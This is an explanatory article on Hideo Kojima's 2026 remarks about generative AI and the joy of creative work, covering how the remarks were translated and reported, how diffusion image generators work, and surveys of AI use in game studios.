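# Hideo Kojima's worry about AI in creative work

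## What Kojima said in the interview

Hideo Kojima is the Japanese video game director behind *Metal Gear*, a series that began in 1987. Admirers call him the father of the stealth genre, in which the player slips past enemies instead of fighting them. Some consider him the first auteur in games, according to hube's magazine profile *Hideo Kojima*. In 2015 he left the publisher Konami and founded his own studio, Kojima Productions, whose first game was *Death Stranding*. On 30 October 2026 he told reporters in Tokyo that artificial intelligence speeds up production and that this is good. He also said that the pleasure of creating lies in the making and that he worries about where that pleasure is going. If nothing restrains AI, he added, it might one day take on the creative part of the work too.

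Kojima was talking about generative AI, which is software that uses patterns learned from many examples to produce images, text, sound, video or code from an instruction. The instruction, usually in words, is called a prompt. Kojima spoke more loosely of "AI" and of giving orders to a computer, but he described a person asking for a picture, rejecting it and asking again, which is prompting.

Kojima spoke to a group of reporters at the press preview of "Beyond the Strand: The Odyssey of Creation and Endeavor", the day before it opened. Kojima Productions held the exhibition for its tenth anniversary at the Azabudai Hills Gallery, from 31 October to 20 December. もぐ水 (2026) published the interview on 1 November as *「作っている過程が本当のものづくり」* (roughly, "the process of making is the real craft") on the Japanese site Game*Spark. The trade site GameBusiness.jp republished it a day later as もぐ水's *コジマプロダクション設立10周年*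 (2026) and filed it under generative AI.

The Chinese games site A9VG also took part in the group interview. On 10 November its sister site DoNews published a long transcript, *小岛秀夫谈工作室十周年*, which includes both of Kojima's answers on AI. An English translation of that transcript is two translations away from what he said, which matters for one phrase in particular.

Most of the interview had nothing to do with AI. Reporters asked about the studio's first decade, how Kojima picks actors and musicians, and the two-way video screens he used to direct a Los Angeles shoot from Tokyo during the pandemic. But his reason for holding the exhibition was the same idea that underlies his answers about AI. In DoNews' transcript, he said that playing games is fun but making them is more fun. He exhibited rough early drafts, some of them rather feeble by his own account, so that visitors might think they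 could do this too and a few young people might go into creative work. XOKURA's *Spotlight* (2026), an English digest of the Japanese interview, attaches the line about process and craft to this explanation.

### The two answers on AI

The interviewer first asked whether Kojima found current technology good enough for the stories he wanted to tell, noting that AI was spreading in graphics, motion capture (recording an actor's movements to animate a character) and other areas.

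Kojima began by saying that games depend heavily on technology. When he entered the industry forty years ago, they had 2D graphics in sixteen colours, electronic beeps and characters who could not speak. Games later gained tens of thousands of colours, then 3D, then performances by real actors and music that sounded as the musicians had made it. Storage and schedules still set limits, he said, but technology keeps making new things possible. He then turned to AI, remarking with a laugh that this was presumably what everybody wanted to hear about.

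Kojima began with Photoshop and word processors, tools that came out of digital development and made work more convenient and efficient. AI came out of the same development, he said, and has kept getting cleverer, so that the tool has become what DoNews renders as 执行人员, "staff who carry things out". He explained the term using his own studio, where some employees are responsible for the central ideas and others produce things to a creator's instructions. He regards these as different kinds of work.

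An executor is the person or system that carries out someone else's creative instruction. Kojima had no single word for the other role, but he described the job of a creative lead, the person or system that decides what a work should be and judges when it is right. He said that once AI can do the executing, the people who used to do it will have to move to creative work, which he called a big change. He did not say how many of them could make the move, or how many studios would want them to.

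Kojima took it for granted that things are heading this way, and he saw greater efficiency and shorter schedules as benefits. That is a significant concession from a director who had said earlier in the interview that a game often takes four or five years.

Kojima said that the best part of drawing, for him, is the drawing itself, not finishing the picture. He said the pleasure of making a clay pot is likewise in shaping it by hand. He contrasted this with someone telling a computer what to make, rejecting the result, and getting a new version. He acknowledged that people can work that way and that it is efficient, but he found it a bit boring given how he understands creation.

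His last examples were model kits, jigsaw puzzles and Lego. A model kit comes out the same shape whoever builds it, yet people enjoy building it. This example makes the point more clearly than the picture or the pot, because someone who draws both decides what the picture will be and makes it, so the fun could come from either. Someone who builds a kit follows the instructions and decides nothing about the result, so the fun must come from putting it together.

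In DoNews' transcript, Kojima said he was "a little worried" about the future of this joy of creating. He thought the next five to ten years should be all right, but that if AI keeps developing without restraint, it may become capable even of creative work. He said such a future might come some day, and added with a laugh that he would no longer be alive to see it. (He had made a similar remark about AI and art in June, as Gach (2026) reported in *Hideo Kojima Says He’s Not Interested In AI*.) He wanted to hand the baton to younger people and let them decide what to do about that future.

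A reporter then asked what the world would want from human creators if AI could replace more and more work. Kojima saw no new demand on creators, only a change in the process. Until now, he had come up with an idea and given instructions, and other people had carried them out. He called these people, "in a sense", executors working under the creator. From now on, he said, computers will do much of the work that creators once needed other people for. He was plainly describing his own position as the person who gives the instructions.

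Kojima then discussed how creators spend their time, using composing as an example. He said that telling somebody "please write a song like this", waiting, and nodding when it arrives is not composing. For him, the interesting part is the repeated trying and failing in between, which gets his adrenaline going, and he does not want a future without it. The example fits how he says he works. Asked earlier about his partners, he had rejected the arrangement in which a musician hands over a finished song for use in promotion. He wants to work on the game while the musician works alongside him on the music.

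He also acknowledged that making things has become easier and much more efficient, and said this might help build a good future, depending on how people use it. He said that anyone who only wants a product can order it from a machine. He concluded that real creation and manufacturing products are different things, though he did not claim that they never overlap. In a later answer, he recalled that he made the first *Metal Gear Solid* without market research, filling it with whatever he liked and wanted to make, and that it sold unexpectedly well.

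### From the Japanese to a headline

On 4 November, Đorđe P (2026) translated passages of the interview into English for the games site Automaton, in *Hideo Kojima says AI lacks what makes the creative process fun*. The headline and opening paragraph both emphasize enjoyment. Kojima felt some anxiety about a future without "the fun of the creative process". A day later, GamesRadar+ quoted that translation in *Metal Gear creator Hideo Kojima says he'll be dead by then*, whose headline continues that he "worries AI will eventually 'play a key role' in creative fields".

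The headline changes what Kojima said, even as the article quotes him in English. He says "I'm worried about where things are headed", and the first half of that sentence shows that his worry is about the enjoyment that comes with the process of making something. He mentions the key role in the next sentence, as a forecast qualified by "if" and "might". The headline drops both words and presents the forecast as his worry.

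His second answer supports the narrower reading. In it, he says he does not want a future without trial and error, and he does not mention how large a part AI plays. XOKURA, which worked separately from the Japanese text, reported the worry about the joy of making and the five to ten years but left out the forecast. In fairness to the headline writer, the two statements are next to each other and a "but" connects the reassurance to the forecast, so a listener could reasonably hear some unease in both. Still, he laughed as he gave the forecast and passed it on to the next generation, and he returned to the loss of enjoyment in his second answer.

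Other outlets varied in how closely they followed what Kojima said. The title of TweakPC's *Hideo Kojima warnt vor KI und sieht Kreativität in Gefahr* (2026), which cites GamesRadar+, means he "warns against AI and sees creativity in danger". The summary under it is more accurate, saying that AI speeds up development but that, for him, a central part of creative work is lost. The title of PlayGround.ru's *Хидэо Кодзима назвал разработку игр с использованием нейросетей унылой и неинтересной* describes all game development with AI as dull and uninteresting, although Kojima had been talking about ordering pictures from a computer. In Italian, Tagliaferri's *Per Hideo Kojima l’intelligenza artificiale è efficiente* describes the danger as Kojima did, as a possible loss of pleasure in the creative process.

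Headlines are one source of drift and translation is another. On the main points the English and the Chinese compare as follows.

| Point | English, as quoted by GamesRadar+ | Chinese in DoNews, put into English |
|---|---|---|
| Making a picture by prompting | "not a form of creation that I find particularly interesting" | a bit boring, going by creation as he understands it |
| The enjoyment of making | "I'm worried about where things are headed" | a little worried about what it will become |
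| The near future | "fine for the next five to ten years" | the next five to ten years should still be no problem |
| The condition | "if AI remains unrestricted" | if AI goes on developing like this without any restraint |
| The forecast | AI might start "playing a key role even in the creative field" | perhaps AI could be fully capable even of creative work |

The last row matters most. Playing a key role is different from being fully capable, and an AI system could do either without the other. A system that paints every background in an animated film plays a key role in it without being able to direct the film. A studio might also have a system that could direct, and still keep a human director. The Chinese phrase, 完全胜任, means being fully up to a job, which is the stronger claim about what AI could do, but it leaves open whether anyone would let AI do it.

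The English translation also has "the creative field" where the Chinese has "creative work" (创意工作). The English phrase suggests a sector, such as games, film or music, and AI would not need a lifetime to become important in a sector. The Chinese phrase also appears a few sentences earlier in the transcript, where it refers to the work that people who carry out ideas will have to move into once AI displaces them. On this reading, Kojima's forecast is that AI will first take over carrying out ideas, people will move to coming up with them, and AI may then become able to do that too, acting as creative lead. This explains the word "even", which is in both translations, and makes better sense of Kojima's expectation that he will not live to see the day. Two translations are not enough to establish his exact Japanese words, but both of his answers distinguish people with ideas from people who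 carry them out, and the Chinese wording fits that distinction.

The condition also differs slightly between the two versions. "Unrestricted" suggests a lack of rules imposed on AI. The Chinese 毫无节制 is closer to "without moderation", which could equally refer to the pace at which companies develop the technology. Kojima named no law, authority or particular limit in either version, so there is little reason to read the remark as a call for regulation.

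It is not quite clear what Kojima thought would be fine for five to ten years. XOKURA took him to mean the joy of making. But in the other two versions, the reassurance comes between his worry about enjoyment and his forecast about creative work, so he may have meant that people will go on enjoying their work for that long, that AI will not be capable of creative work before then, or some of both.

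### The argument in steps

Set out in order, with the forecast in its stronger Chinese form, Kojima's two answers come to this:

1. Creative production contains two kinds of work: deciding what to make, and carrying out those decisions.
2. Earlier digital tools, such as Photoshop and word processors, made work more efficient. AI goes further and becomes an executor itself.
3. As it does so, production gets faster, which is good, and the people who used to execute must move to creative work.
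4. For a creator, the enjoyment of creating lies mainly in the process of making, with its trial and error, and much less in having the finished thing.
5. Prompting a computer and correcting its results leaves out most of that process. (Kojima implies this when he calls it boring; he does not spell it out.)
6. Someone who only wants a product therefore loses nothing by handing the making to AI, but a creator may lose the enjoyment. This is his worry.
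7. The next five to ten years should be fine. If AI goes on developing without restraint, however, it may one day be fully capable of the creative work as well.
8. Easier and faster making could also help to build a good future, depending on how people use it, and the younger generation must decide what to do.

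## How Kojima has spoken of AI and used it since 2018

Kojima had been talking about AI for at least eight years before the Tokyo interview, though the earliest record is second-hand. In late October 2018 Gabe Newell, who runs the games company Valve, emailed Elon Musk about a visit from Kojima. Newell wrote that Kojima had come to talk about his new game and had "mentioned the importance he places on future work in AI". Newell had offered to introduce him to the people at OpenAI, and also to Musk, because Kojima longs to go into space and wanted a tour of SpaceX. The exchange became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and PC Gamer's *Thanks to Musk v. Altman lawsuit, it's now public record* quotes it at length.

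This evidence is thin, because Newell relayed only one clause of a conversation, and in 2018 "future work in AI" could have meant smarter video game enemies as easily as software that makes images. Still, it shows that Kojima was interested in AI well before the generative AI boom.

His next recorded remark came around the end of 2022, when the games site IGN asked him about the future of his studio and he answered that he would one day become an AI. Domínguez, in *Hideo Kojima wants to become an AI after death*, took him to mean that he would go on making games that way. The remark is weak evidence of his views, but taken literally it describes an AI directing games, which he later hoped would not happen.

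By mid-2023 he was firmer that humans should control AI. At the New York premiere of a documentary about him, he said he did not think AI would take over and that humans should be above it. If he gave an AI an order and it did not listen, he would "gut that AI", according to 80 Level's *Hideo Kojima Doesn't Think AI Would Take Over*. He said a big-budget game might take about 600 people four years, and that AI might reduce the team to 300, although the creator would still have to spend time telling the AI what to do. He did not say then what would happen to the other 300, but in Tokyo three years later he expected the people whom AI displaces to move into creative work.

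### The busy year of 2025

Shortly before the release of *Death Stranding 2* in June 2025, Kojima gave hube his fullest account of what AI can and cannot make. He said AI needs an enormous database and can only process and organise what already exists, and he called the result a "second brew". In his view, AI can make formulaic blockbusters, sequels, remakes and imitations of a dead artist's style, but it cannot make a work for which no reference data exists, though perhaps it will in fifty years. He compared the human task to a racing game in which the player competes against a "ghost", a replay of the player's own earlier run. He said people have to keep moving ahead, and AI will absorb what they do and follow.

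In the same conversation, the interviewer turned to another subject and suggested that people might lose the ability to tell reality from illusion. Kojima replied that technology that could cause this should not become widely accessible until safeguards and legal frameworks exist. This demand is more definite than anything in his Tokyo remark about AI developing without restraint.

Several shorter statements followed. In August he said that generative AI would open a distinct new era of games, as GamesRadar+'s *Hideo Kojima says AI could "play a role" in helping ourselves* recalls, and Kotaku (2026) has him ranking its importance for game development with the jump to 3D. At Brazil Game Show he told Rolling Stone Brasil that in future AI will make remakes and sequels, a remark that MP1st's *Hideo Kojima Thinks AI Will Eventually Create Remakes and Sequels* (2025) put into English. (He had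 released a sequel himself that summer.)

In October, Wired Japan posted a brief Instagram reel from a visit to Kojima's studio, according to Palumbo's *Hideo Kojima Sees Creating Together with AI*. Kojima said in it that many people use AI to come up with ideas, but he thinks of it "as more of a friend". He would lead the creative part and leave the tedious tasks to AI, which would cut cost and time. He called this creating together with AI, as opposed to just using it, with himself staying one step ahead. Notebookcheck's *Hideo Kojima says AI is “a friend,” not a threat to creativity* gives its own examples of such tasks, namely animation, motion capture and the behaviour of computer-controlled characters, but Kojima did not name any in the words it quotes.

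Kojima also had misgivings about AI in 2025, though the reel alone would suggest he was an enthusiast. In an interview about *Death Stranding 2* with the Japanese site Denfaminicogamer, he said he was anxious about people's relationship with the internet and AI, and that "humans need coincidence". Automaton West's *Death Stranding 2 is Hideo Kojima’s way of telling us* (2025) interprets this as a theme of the game, that people should not let the internet or AI hijack their decisions. GamesRadar+ reported that he more or less hates the AI assistant in his phone.

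Towards the end of the year, he told the Washington Post that people need to educate themselves to live as "a new kind of human" amid too much information, and that AI might both supply the information and help with the education. He complained that films, novels, music and games no longer seem as special as they once did, because they stream endlessly to people who make no effort to find them, and he expected AI to speed this up. But he also saw a gain in easier access, since country, religion or custom had shut many people out of such works in the twentieth century.

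In December he compared AI with smartphones in the business magazine Nikkei Xtrend. He said everyone criticized smartphones when they came out, and now many people cannot live without them. GamesRadar+'s *Metal Gear Solid and Death Stranding creator Hideo Kojima* translated his conclusion as "we can't go back". Insider Gaming reported that he also feared AI would spoil people, and suggested that they choose to reduce its involvement or have days without it.

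These worries all concern people who use AI or consume what it produces. In 2025 Kojima said little about what creators might lose to AI.

### AI inside his own games

When Kojima talks about AI in his games, he usually doesn't mean generating pictures. He gave his clearest account of using it in production at a conference in Riyadh in August 2025, where he explained that the studio had scanned the actors in *Death Stranding 2* and built "an AI machine learning rig" to make their digital copies move as the real people do. A rig is the set of digital controls that moves a character's face and body. Notebookcheck names Elle Fanning and Shioli Kutsuna among those scanned. Kojima said twice that the work took "so much time", called the result "okay" and wanted more realism in his next project. The example fits his picture of AI as a labour-saving friend rather badly, because the studio spent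 a great deal of labour using it to get closer to a human performance.

His other interest is how enemies behave. In December 2025 he told CNN, as quoted by Creative Bloq, that "rather than having AI create visuals or anything like that", he would like to use it in a game's control systems. Enemies could then change their behaviour according to each player's experience, actions and patterns. According to The Express Tribune's summary of his reasoning, players move and decide differently, but many games still give enemies such limited logic that encounters repeat themselves, and AI could adjust for these differences. He hoped this would deepen play, but did not present it as a system the studio had finished.

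The distinction matters to understanding his worry. An enemy that adapts to the player does something no employee could do by hand, since nobody can watch every player and redesign the fight. It doesn't take drawing away from people who like to draw, and a designer still has to decide what makes a good fight.

AI also appears in Kojima's stories. In *Metal Gear Solid 2* and *Metal Gear Solid 4*, a group of AIs secretly controls much of the world, and fans often treat the games as warnings. But in a Wired video at the end of 2025, Kojima said *Metal Gear Solid 2* was about data gaining a will of its own, not about AI. He did not want that future but thinks the world is heading for it, PC Gamer (2025) reported.

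### The Prada film

On 26 May 2026 the Danish director Nicolas Winding Refn posted the teaser for a six-minute film that he and the fashion house Prada had made with generative AI. Refn is a friend of Kojima's, and a character in the *Death Stranding* games has his face. In the film, AI-generated versions of him and Kojima travel through space in a flying saucer and land on an alien planet, where an octopus-like monster attacks. A blonde woman uses telepathy to free their craft, and they end up at the Hotel Chelsea in New York. The film looks like low-budget science fiction from the 1950s and 1960s.

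The film advertised *Satellites II*, an exhibition by the two men at the hotel from 3 to 7 June, and the exhibition was nothing like it. Hahn (2026), in *PLANET PRADA*, visited on the last day and found custom-built tube televisions playing monologues by Refn and Kojima, a control room full of illuminated buttons that did nothing, and a vending machine with cassette tapes among its gifts. tbreak (2026) passes on the Washington Post's description of the show as deliberately analogue. AI had played a small part in the first *Satellites*, in Tokyo in 2025, where visitors could take home cassettes of the two men's conversation in what Refn called "AI translated languages", in 032c's *Are Video Games the New Movies?*

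Kojima's part in the film is less clear than most of its angry critics assumed. Refn's studio released the teaser, and Refn gave the statement calling the project "a playful exploration of new creative possibilities through AI technology". His post named Kojima and two other accounts after the word "with", but did not say what any of them did. Aftermath (2026) nevertheless wrote that the pair had made the short, and PC Gamer's *Hideo Kojima finally gets to go to space* accused "two talented creatives" of offloading their work onto the biggest threat that creativity has faced. The headline of *Despite going to space in an AI short film* (Lewis, 2026) credits Refn alone. The safest description is that Kojima let a friend use his likeness in an AI-made advertisement for their joint show, which is a kind of endorsement but not evidence that he prompted or directed anything.

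Fans were still hurt. One asked on X whether Kojima had even played his own games, and Rasidi (2026), in *Hideo Kojima Teams Up With Prada for an AI Film*, used the words "beyond incredibly disappointing" as a headline. A Destructoid writer who had grown up with his games compared the film to a punch in the gut. A writer at Creative Bloq was kinder and wondered whether the film was mocking the stilted look of AI video or celebrating it.

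About ten days after the teaser, the Washington Post published an interview by Gene Park in which Kojima said that "art is life". He said AI could perhaps create art in fifty or a hundred years, but he did not think he would live to see it, and "I'm not interested in it". He added that it was up to young people to find a good way of using technology. The newspaper also reported, in its own words, that he sees AI's best use as a "janitor for creative chores" and wants people to remain present wherever anyone is making art. He was saying that art made by AI did not interest him, not AI altogether as some headlines claimed, since the same article describes a use he sees for AI.

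The Destructoid writer immediately sided with Kojima again. Wolens, in *After everyone hated his AI Prada ad*, doubted the cynical reading that Kojima was simply giving in to criticism, because criticism of a promotional trip to Saudi Arabia had never publicly swayed him. The CNN interview is better evidence for the same conclusion, since Kojima rejected AI visuals in it five months before anyone saw the teaser. It doesn't explain why he then agreed to appear in some. Perhaps he holds his own games to a different standard than a friend's advertisement.

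### DLSS 5 and the lighting in *Death Stranding 2*

In the autumn Kojima had a more concrete case to talk about, Nvidia's DLSS 5. DLSS is a family of AI features from the graphics chip maker. Earlier versions mostly reduced computation by having the game draw smaller pictures, or fewer of them, and using AI to fill in the missing pixels and frames. DLSS 5, which Nvidia announced in March 2026 and released in September with the basketball game *NBA 2K27*, changes how the picture looks.

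NVIDIA says the software runs as a last stage, after the game has drawn a frame in the usual way. It takes the frame's colours and data on how things in it are moving. A neural network picks out objects, materials and light sources, then generates lighting and surface detail that the game could not have computed in time, such as the glow of light through an ear or deeper shadows where two things touch. It produces one frame for each frame it receives, and the same input gives the same output. Developers can choose between models, set how strongly the software changes fine detail and overall tone, and mask off parts of the image, and players can turn it on or off.

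The first demonstrations caused a row within hours. Critics accused Nvidia of laying an AI filter over artists' work, and often cited the altered face of Grace Ashcroft, the heroine of *Resident Evil Requiem*. GamesRadar+'s *Hideo Kojima addresses AI after DLSS 5 hit Death Stranding 2* counts Kojima's game among those caught up in the row. This was partly because *Death Stranding 2* came out for PC in the week of the announcement, and NVIDIA's *New DLSS 4 Games, Plus DLSS 5 Announced At GTC 2026* (2026) promoted the game and DLSS 5 together, although it listed the game with the older DLSS 4.

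Kojima said on the podcast Koji10 in early October that he had "mixed feelings" about AI. He said it is good at colouring old photographs and could easily restore old films, which people still do by hand. But as the creator of the original, he would not want anyone to change it much, because he had chosen his lighting for a reason. He said he would feel differently if AI could understand his intent. He disliked the idea of AI making changes on its own, but then hesitated, saying it might be different if he controlled the AI in his own work.

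Nvidia's usual defence does not answer this objection. According to TechSpot, the company stresses that DLSS 5 leaves models and textures alone and that all the changes come from newly generated lighting. That may reassure someone worried about a character's face, but Kojima said he had chosen the lighting for a reason. A director might, for example, leave half a man's face in the dark because the audience should not trust him yet. The frame does not contain that reason, so a network that makes shadows more realistic can undo the choice while working as intended. The developer's controls are a better answer, because an artist who knows the reason can mask that face or turn the effect down. Kojima said he might feel differently in that case.

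He also conceded that the technology "will probably become standard". He said AI might eventually do all such work automatically, and in a hundred years the resolution might be higher still, "but I don't much like the idea". GamingBolt's *Metal Gear Creator Doesn’t Like AI Tech Like DLSS 5* applied this to AI replacing engineers and production teams. But Kojima had been discussing remasters and restoration, so the remark is weak support for any general view about jobs.

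### Did he change his mind?

Kojima's view of the division of labour between himself and AI has hardly changed. In 2023 he described giving AI orders, and in 2025 he described leading while it saves time. He described it as a janitor in June 2026 and as an executor in Tokyo that October. Calling AI a "friend" is consistent with this view, because he gives the friend the tedious tasks.

Kojima has come to sound less enthusiastic about AI, but the change has been less steady than the headlines suggest. He tends to sound pleased when asked about schedules and costs, and wary when asked about art or about somebody altering his work. Reporters asked more questions of the second kind in 2026, which probably explains some of the apparent change.

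Kojima's two forecasts are compatible, though their figures differ. In June he spoke of fifty or a hundred years and doubted that he would see AI make art. In Tokyo, less than five months later, he gave a figure of five to ten years. That was how long he felt safe, not a prediction of when AI would arrive, and he still expected to be dead by the time AI took on creative work.

What he was forecasting did change. He had spoken to hube about works for which no reference data exists, and to the Washington Post about art. In Tokyo he spoke about creative work, which is a lower bar because a system could do a designer's job well enough for a studio without anyone calling the result art. He may have come to think that AI is nearer, or he may just have been answering a question about games production. His feelings about the prospect differ more clearly. In June it did not interest him, and in Tokyo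 he mentioned it alongside something that worried him a little.

His reason for that worry, that the pleasure of drawing lies in the drawing itself, is also the newest part of the record. Before Tokyo he had objected that AI rehashes old work, makes art less special and misses an artist's intentions, but he had said little about the maker's enjoyment. The new reason is hard to square with the idea of AI as a janitor, because if the pleasure is in the drawing, some of the work he had been happy to give away as chores is the enjoyable part. A director can call background painting a chore because he has never had to do it or never wanted to, but the person who paints the backgrounds may have taken the job because they enjoy painting them.

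## How AI goes from a tool to the one that carries out the work

A person painting a background makes hundreds of small decisions that the director, who sees it as a single task, never hears about. When software goes from being a tool to carrying out the work, it takes over those decisions.

### One picture made twice

Suppose an artist has to paint a courier wading across a flooded street at dusk. In Photoshop (leaving aside the generative features Adobe has added to it), she starts with an empty canvas. She sketches a few rough thumbnails to decide where the courier stands and how much of the street to show. Then she draws every line herself, including the wrong ones, and may discover as she draws that the coat hides the arm holding the lantern. She makes the lantern the brightest thing in the picture and paints the reflections to match. She adds detail last, taking some care over the water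 near the courier and leaving the far end of the street vague because nobody will look there. Photoshop blends her colours, and its textured brushes lay down thousands of specks she doesn't place individually, but only after she picks a brush and a spot.

To get the picture by prompting, the artist might type these forty words: "A courier in a red coat wades across a flooded street at dusk, carrying a lantern in her left hand; low camera, long reflections, shuttered shops on both sides, light rain, muted blue shadows, painted in thick visible oil brushstrokes." A few seconds later she has four pictures. In one the courier is tiny, and in another she holds the lantern in the wrong hand. The artist picks the one closest to what she wants, types a correction, looks at the result and types another.

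In this prompt-and-correct loop, she is still the creative lead, and the software carries out the work. She has decided some of the composition (a low camera, shops on both sides) but not where anything stands. She has chosen the time of day and the colour of the shadows, but the software has placed the shadows. She has drawn no lines, and she has a say over detail only when she spots something she dislikes.

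### From noise to picture

Most image generators learn by repairing damaged pictures. Training starts with a picture and its caption, and the software mixes the picture with random noise, like the static on an old television:

noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise

The number a runs from 1, a clean picture, down to 0, pure noise. At a = 0.01, the picture keeps a tenth of its strength and the noise hides nearly everything. A neural network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and estimates the noise. The training software compares the estimate with the noise it added and adjusts the network to reduce the error. It repeats this over many millions of pictures.

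To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise, with no picture underneath. The network guesses the noise anyway, and turning the formula round gives a guess at the picture:

guessed picture = (noisy picture − √(1 − a) × guessed noise) ÷ √a

The first guess is a blur, because almost anything could lie under so much noise. So the software moves only a little way towards it, lowers the noise level and runs the network again. Ho, Jain and Abbeel, who gave this method its modern form in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), used a thousand steps. Later systems use a few dozen or fewer.

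The prompt takes the place of the caption, but on its own it steers the picture rather weakly. Ho and Salimans strengthened it in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) by having the network guess twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without:

guided guess = guess without prompt + w × (guess with prompt − guess without prompt)

If the guess for one point is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it, the difference is 0.10. Setting w to 5 multiplies that difference by five and adds the result to 0.20, which gives 0.70. A high w makes the picture follow the prompt more literally, but it also reduces variety and often makes the colours garish.

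The early steps set the large shapes, and the later steps add texture. The software therefore fixes the courier's position, based on the prompt and the starting noise, before the image is recognizable. An artist who dislikes that position can ask for new noise, but this also changes the rest of the image.

Parts of this process have changed in the systems of 2026. Many work on a compressed version of the picture and expand it at the end. Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 models use flow matching, in which the network learns the direction that leads from noise to picture along a straight line, so it needs fewer steps. Other systems are autoregressive, meaning they predict each piece of the picture from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. OpenAI described GPT-4o's image generator (2025) that way. GLM-Image, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in January 2026, uses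 an autoregressive model for the layout and a diffusion model for the detail. OpenAI and Google publish little about how their newest systems work. In all of these systems, the software makes the picture from a person's short description.

### Counting the decisions

Information theory measures the length of a description in bits, where one bit answers a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Claude Shannon, who founded the field, estimated in 1951 that ordinary English carries roughly one bit per letter. The courier prompt has about 240 characters, and a string of descriptive words is harder to predict than ordinary prose, so 300 bits is a fair guess, compared with eight million bits in a one-megabyte image file.

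Choosing one of four results answers two yes-or-no questions, so it adds at most two bits, and fifty rounds add at most a hundred. The artist has then contributed about 400 bits in total, or one twenty-thousandth of the file. Typed corrections add more, but if each has about thirty letters, fifty of them add 1,500 bits, which raises her total to only about one four-thousandth of the file.

Nearly everything the artist did not specify comes from patterns the model learned from other people's pictures, and hardly any of it comes from chance. The software makes its starting noise from a seed, a single number usually 32 or 64 bits long, so somebody with the same model, prompt, seed and settings can make practically the same picture again.

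Bits are a rough measure of who decides, because counting them ignores how much each one matters. The word "dusk" takes a handful of bits and changes the whole picture, while the grain of the wet stone may take a million bits that nobody cares about. The Photoshop painter did not choose all eight million bits either, since the brush produced the specks. A photographer chooses a place, a moment and a frame and lets the camera record the rest, and most people still consider the photographer the author of the photograph.

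The count also understates what directors contribute. Kojima's instruction to a human artist may be no longer than a prompt, so by this measure he contributes almost nothing to his own backgrounds. The figure is better read as a measure of how much of the work a person carries out. Read that way, it supports Kojima's description of AI as an executor but doesn't show how good the creative lead is.

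Artists who want to do more of the work themselves can start with a sketch. Suppose the artist first draws the street in 200 straight strokes on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points. Each end of a stroke takes about 20 bits to specify, so the sketch can carry up to 8,000 bits, twenty times what she gave by prompting and choosing. The software can add a moderate amount of noise to her sketch and begin from there, skipping the early steps that would have settled the composition without her. For closer control, Zhang, Rao and Agrawala trained an extra network in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) that keeps the result close to an outline, a pose or a map of distances from the viewer.

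She masks the hand holding the lantern, and the software redraws only that area. She can repaint the windows herself, mask the coat and keep making such changes all afternoon. By the end she has made a good share of the decisions and lost much of the time she saved. Whether the same program carries out the work or is close to a tool can therefore depend on how a person uses it.

Professionals seem to want this sort of control. According to Nature Asia's *コンピューターサイエンス:AIツールが創造的なビデオゲーム開発を支援*, Katja Hofmann and her colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 27 game developers in creative teams, who stressed that they need to keep adjusting each element throughout the design process. The team then trained a model on seven years of human gameplay from the battle game *Bleeding Edge*. The model generates sequences of play that follow the game's rules, and designers can alter its output repeatedly.

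### How a large studio divides the work

The Computer Entertainment Supplier's Association (CESA), Japan's games industry body, told the economy ministry in *ゲーム産業の課題・提言について* (2026) that a big console game costs at least four billion yen and takes four years or more, with up to 300 people working on it in a given month. Budgets above ten billion yen are now standard for games aimed at the world market. CESA complained of a shortage of skilled developers and said it was urgent to make work more efficient with AI and other means. Kojima's shoots add to the length of his projects. He told reporters that filming the actors takes about two years, according to DoNews.

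The director decides what the game is about and how it should feel. Under him, leads for art, animation, programming, sound and design turn that into plans and check the finished work. Artists specialise, so for a courier's coat, a concept artist draws several versions, the art lead picks one, a modeller builds it in 3D, another artist paints the surface, and an animator makes it move. A studio may send part of the work to an outsourcing company, or share whole portions of the game with a co-development partner. WN Hub's *GDC Trends Report 2026* (2026) lists the growth of co-development among the year's main trends.

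Nearly everyone in this chain does both of the jobs Kojima separates, having ideas and carrying them out. The director asks for a coat, and the concept artist who draws it decides on the collar. The modeller who works from her drawing has to invent the back, which she never drew. Each person's decisions leave fewer for the next. An AI system that makes the finished coat from the director's sentence replaces several layers of these small creative decisions as well as the handwork.

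### What studios give to AI so far

Surveys published in 2026 put AI use at 29% to 100%, largely because they covered different people and different kinds of use. The most detailed is the *2026 State of the Game Industry*, published in January by the Game Developers Conference (GDC), a trade event in San Francisco. Of the more than 2,300 people in the industry who responded, 36% used generative AI at work. The figure was 30% at game studios and 58% at publishers, support companies and marketing firms.

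GDC published the next edition of its survey in November, drawing on more than 2,600 people in 69 countries (Takahashi, 2026, *GDC survey captures changing game professional views of AI adoption*). It found that 40% of game developers use generative AI (Lane, 2026, *40% of game developers use generative AI according to a new report*). The rise from 36% may be real, but the January survey had a margin of error of three points, and GDC had since sought a more international sample. In a different survey, use fell from 36% in 2025 to 29% in early 2026 (Outlook Respawn, 2026, *Survey Indicates Falling Generative AI Use Among Game Developers*).

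Studio bosses give far higher figures. The consultancy Vivrato interviewed 101 of them, mostly in North America and Europe, and 94% said their studios used AI in at least one of nine stages of production, according to VGC's *Report finds that 94% of studios use AI* (2026). Vivrato's founder was interested in more than generative AI, and mentioned software that predicts which players will quit and automation that tests games by fixed rules. The bosses also rated how deeply AI was built into production, and 52% gave it three out of ten or less. In Europe, 70% reported using AI for art, assets and animation, compared with 53% in North America.

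In Japan, CESA surveyed 1,349 developers at an industry conference and found that 85.8% used generative AI. Haddick (2026), in *Over 85 Percent Of Japanese Game Developers Are Using AI*, compared this with 51% the year before and saw a significant rise. But the 51% was a share of companies, from a survey of 54, according to WN Hub's *A survey reveals that 51% of Japanese video game developers incorporate generative*. It should be compared with CESA's 2026 company survey, which Haddick also reports. In that survey, 26 of 53 companies (49%) used generative AI, so the share had barely changed. Only 12 used it for visual assets. The two 2026 results can both be right, because one large company may employ many of the developers who answered, and some of them use a chatbot only for office chores.

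The GDC figures on tasks are more useful for testing Kojima's picture of AI as the one that carries out the work. The middle column below gives the share of AI users who use AI for each task, and the last column converts that to a share of all respondents.

| Task | Among AI users | Among all respondents (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Research and brainstorming | 81% | 29% |
| Emails, scheduling and other daily tasks | 47% | 17% |
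| Help with code | 47% | 17% |
| Prototyping | 35% | 13% |
| Testing and debugging | 22% | 8% |
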